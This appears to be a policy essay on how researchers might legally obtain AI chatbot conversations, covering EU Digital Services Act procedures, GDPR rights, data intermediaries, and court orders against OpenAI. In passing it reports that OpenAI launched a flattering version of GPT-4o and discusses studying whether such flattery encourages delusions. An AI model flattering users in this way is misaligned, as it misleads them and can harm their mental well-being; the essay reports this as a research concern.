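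The company can't refuse outright, but it can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative. Commercial concerns may justify stricter security but don't automatically justify withholding the data.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
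| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Ask for changes to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Company and regulator, if the regulator agrees to take part | 20 working days |
| Mediate, at the company's expense | Company and regulator | 40 working days |

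If every step took the maximum time, the process would last more than seven and a half months. A company could also challenge the request in Ireland, as a law firm explains on Mondaq.

Parts of the regulation would suit a trust well. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment, which a third party such as a trust could run. The operator has to give each researcher a personal login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power, which UK Biobank's imaging researchers said they lacked. Companies must also supply any documentation researchers need to understand the data. For preference comparisons, this could arguably include the instructions given to raters.

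### Does the law reach ordinary chats?

A service qualifies for the strictest DSA rules if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million such users for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March 31, 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The European Commission classifies ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that it is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules.

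People often use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear whether researchers could request those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see an argument that they could, because OpenAI has to assess the risks of its search service and "related systems", which may include the chat function. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) had proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, but the DSA has no such category.

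The answer matters for research on flattery because the European Commission's examples of data that researchers may request include the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of its product on real users. OpenAI relied partly on a user trial when it decided to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o. The Digital Services Act lists harm to mental well-being as a risk, so a team studying whether flattery encourages delusions could make a good case for seeing the results of a similar trial.

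OpenAI's reward-model data would be harder to get. The company could object that the data contains trade secrets, and the regulator could respond by moving the work into a secure environment. But if the regulator accepted that training a chatbot was unrelated to the company's search service, the team would get none of the data.

Companies may also dispute what counts as data. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that the DSA leaves the word undefined and that platforms take it to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets that they define in advance. Such datasets would not let a researcher read the individual cases behind a strange result.

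Even the widest reading of Article 40 would cover only designated services. Researchers could study Google's AI summaries because they appear in Google's search engine, but they couldn't use it to compare ChatGPT with Claude unless the Commission designated Claude too. They would also have to apply separately for each company's data.

### The first applications

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an application they and a colleague submitted on October 28, 2025, the day the EU's portal opened. They wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

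In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven conditions. All three researchers worked at Dutch universities but hadn't proved it, because their documents were in a language the Irish regulator couldn't accept. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but learned that the Dutch regulator's opinion wasn't binding and that Irish law governed the decision.

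Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They now see an application as a legal procedure that a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer should help prepare. Few small non-profits have such a team. A trust could employ one to help many researchers, and could arrange the secure environment before anyone applied.

Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a September talk about the process by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to the notes, regulators still hadn't approved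 any application for private data, and the catalogues in which companies describe their data were "highly superficial". Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study Google's AI summaries, but they may mean only that it has applied.

The Commission has been tougher about public data. It fined X for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers. X had set narrow eligibility rules, delayed reviews and blocked researchers from collecting posts automatically, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* adds that companies can't reject a request for public data just because the researcher has no institution or lives outside the EU. The case shows that the Commission will enforce access, but the fine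 came almost two years after the investigation began.

### What went wrong with voluntary access

Facebook tried voluntary access on a large scale. In 2018, after a scandal over how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data, the company agreed to share data through Social Science One, an organisation led by the academics Gary King and Nathaniel Persily. Independent academics would choose the projects, and charitable foundations would pay for them. This arrangement was close to what a conversation archive would need, except that Facebook still prepared the data.

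Privacy concerns held up the main dataset until 2020. It contained statistics about web links that people had shared on Facebook, with noise added for differential privacy. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, the ones whose political leanings it couldn't determine. Researchers had already based studies on the dataset.

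Facebook called this a mistake, and a legal duty wouldn't prevent honest mistakes. But under the DSA, a regulator could order a correction, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the rules. Giglietto found the error because he had a second source, so even researchers with a legal right to data would benefit from donated chats to compare it with.

Companies can also end voluntary access whenever they like. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. By contrast, a company that wants to stop giving data under the DSA has to persuade a regulator or a court.

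### Users' own rights

The GDPR gives rights to users rather than researchers. Under Article 15, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Under Article 20, they can get the data they provided in a machine-readable format and pass it to others. These rights support the donation studies described earlier, because a donor can get her chat history even if the company does not want to help researchers.

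Article 20 probably covers a user's questions and clicks but not the model's answers, because the user didn't provide them. Article 15 is broader and would cover answers that contain information about the user. Neither would give a donor the company's reward model or other people's ratings. A company can also withhold material if releasing it would harm someone else's rights, so a chat about Rosa's brother Daniel could lead to a dispute.

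The GDPR's research provisions allow sharing without requiring it. Article 5 treats later use for scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company collected the data, as long as the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. These include collecting no more than the research needs and using pseudonyms where possible. Data on sensitive subjects such as health needs a further justification, which can be explicit consent or a law that permits the research. An AI company may therefore be able to lawfully deposit some chats without asking every user again, though it would normally have to tell them.

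Under the DSA, the company provides the data because the law obliges it to, and researchers are expected to rely on the public interest or their legitimate interests rather than on users' consent. Article 40 could therefore give researchers data from users who would never donate it, but it would remove the choice that makes donation acceptable to many people.

Users' rights may soon get weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its original text would let companies refuse or charge for a request if someone was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might use that wording against someone who wanted her chats in order to donate them. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the package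 would weaken workers' data rights. That could make it harder for groups like Worker Info Exchange to get their members' data.

### A legal status for intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, sets rules for two kinds of organisation that could manage donated chats.

Data intermediaries connect people who have data with people who want to use it. They have to notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity, and they can't use the data for their own purposes. Intermediaries that help individuals exercise their data rights must act in those individuals' best interests. This duty is similar to a trustee's duty of loyalty, and it applies whether or not data is property.

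Data altruism organisations collect data that people give for purposes in the general interest, such as research. To register, an organisation must be non-profit and independent of any profit-making business. It has to record who uses the data and report on its work every year. In return, it can call itself "recognised in the Union". A chat archive could seek this status, but registering would give it no right to any company's records.

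When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the EU's register contained only a handful of data altruism organisations. The Commission wanted to move the rules into the Data Act, make registration voluntary for intermediaries and drop some reporting duties. Lighter rules might attract more organisations, but an archive of private conversations should keep publishing annual reports whether or not the law requires them, because donors have few other ways to find out how researchers use their chats.

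The Omnibus isn't law yet, and the existing laws apply until the EU's member states and the European Parliament agree on it. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the Parliament. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised data.

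### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write regulations that require online services to give researchers information about online safety, but researchers get no right to data until ministers do so. The power belongs to a law designed mainly for search engines and services where users share content with one another, so the regulations would need to deal clearly with private chats between a person and a model. In September 2026 Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded taskforce on access to platform data, was still arguing that British researchers needed better access.

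In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first proposed in 2021, would have let the National Science Foundation approve research projects and required platforms to supply the data. Congress has never passed the bill, which was designed for social media. A new version would have to cover chatbots explicitly and specify whether training feedback counts as platform data.

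Some American laws require AI companies to report on their products, which is much less useful to researchers. Under a California law on companion chatbots, operators must report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Researchers can learn from the companion chatbot reports how many referrals a chatbot made, but they would need the conversations to check how many people needed a referral and didn't get one.

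### What courts can obtain

American courts have forced OpenAI to hand over far more conversations than any researcher has received from it. The New York Times sued the company for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. That order ended in September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the news publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

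That is more than four times as many conversations as WildChat contains. The users had not volunteered, and most were probably unaware of the case. The lawyers could look for evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced articles, but the court's confidentiality rules kept them from using the chats for anything else. No panel considered whether a smaller sample would be enough, and none represented people like Daniel. However, the order shows that OpenAI can prepare a large de-identified sample when it has to, which weakens the objection that doing this for researchers is impractical.

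The case over Adam Raine's death is different because his parents had his chats and chose to make parts of them public. OpenAI said the published extracts lacked context and filed fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check its claim. The lawsuit may also uncover internal documents about how OpenAI trained and tested the model, but the family's lawyers will look for what helps their case, and a settlement could keep the documents private. Neither case gives researchers a way to find out how common a problem is.

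### Should governments compel access?

The best argument for legally requiring companies to share their records is that researchers most need the records that companies have the least reason to share. A legal duty would also apply to every large company at once, so none would have to worry that sharing first would make it look worse than its rivals.

People would have good reason to fear such a law if it made their chats easier for the state to read. The DSA already lets regulators demand data, though only to check whether a company is complying with the DSA. Police can use ordinary warrants to get chats from a company, and an archive would give them a second place to look. The archive might also keep a chat for two years after the user had deleted the original. Texas collected newborns' blood to test for disease, and some of it later went into forensic research, so a promise about why data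 is being collected isn't enough.

A law that compelled access should therefore forbid the use of archived chats in criminal, immigration or intelligence investigations. American health research offers a partial model. With a federal certificate of confidentiality, researchers can usually refuse to hand over identifiable information about participants, even under subpoena. An archive would have to find out whether its work qualified for one.

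An archive could also face conflicting national laws. A US court can order a company to keep chats that a European user has a right to have erased. The DSA covers risks in the EU, so a researcher would struggle to use it to get the chats of people in Nairobi. Sending European chats to a researcher abroad may require extra legal safeguards, and if the regulator sees a risk to the EU's security, it may take longer to decide on the request. An international archive could keep each region's chats in that region, under local law, and combine only checked results. This would be slower than running one central archive, but it would make it harder for a court in one country to demand everyone's conversations.

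A law requiring companies to share records is easiest to defend when the records reveal little about users. A government could require companies to deposit their instructions to raters and AI judges, their preference comparisons and an account of how they used each source of feedback. Researchers studying ordinary conversations could still rely mostly on volunteers and on queries that companies run for them.

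Article 40 grants access for one project at a time, sets an end date, and normally requires each new team to apply separately, so it doesn't create a shared collection like this. The EU could change that by letting a trust receive a standard set of records from every designated company and admit researchers under rules the regulator had approved. The regulator would then have to check one secure environment instead of a new one for each project.
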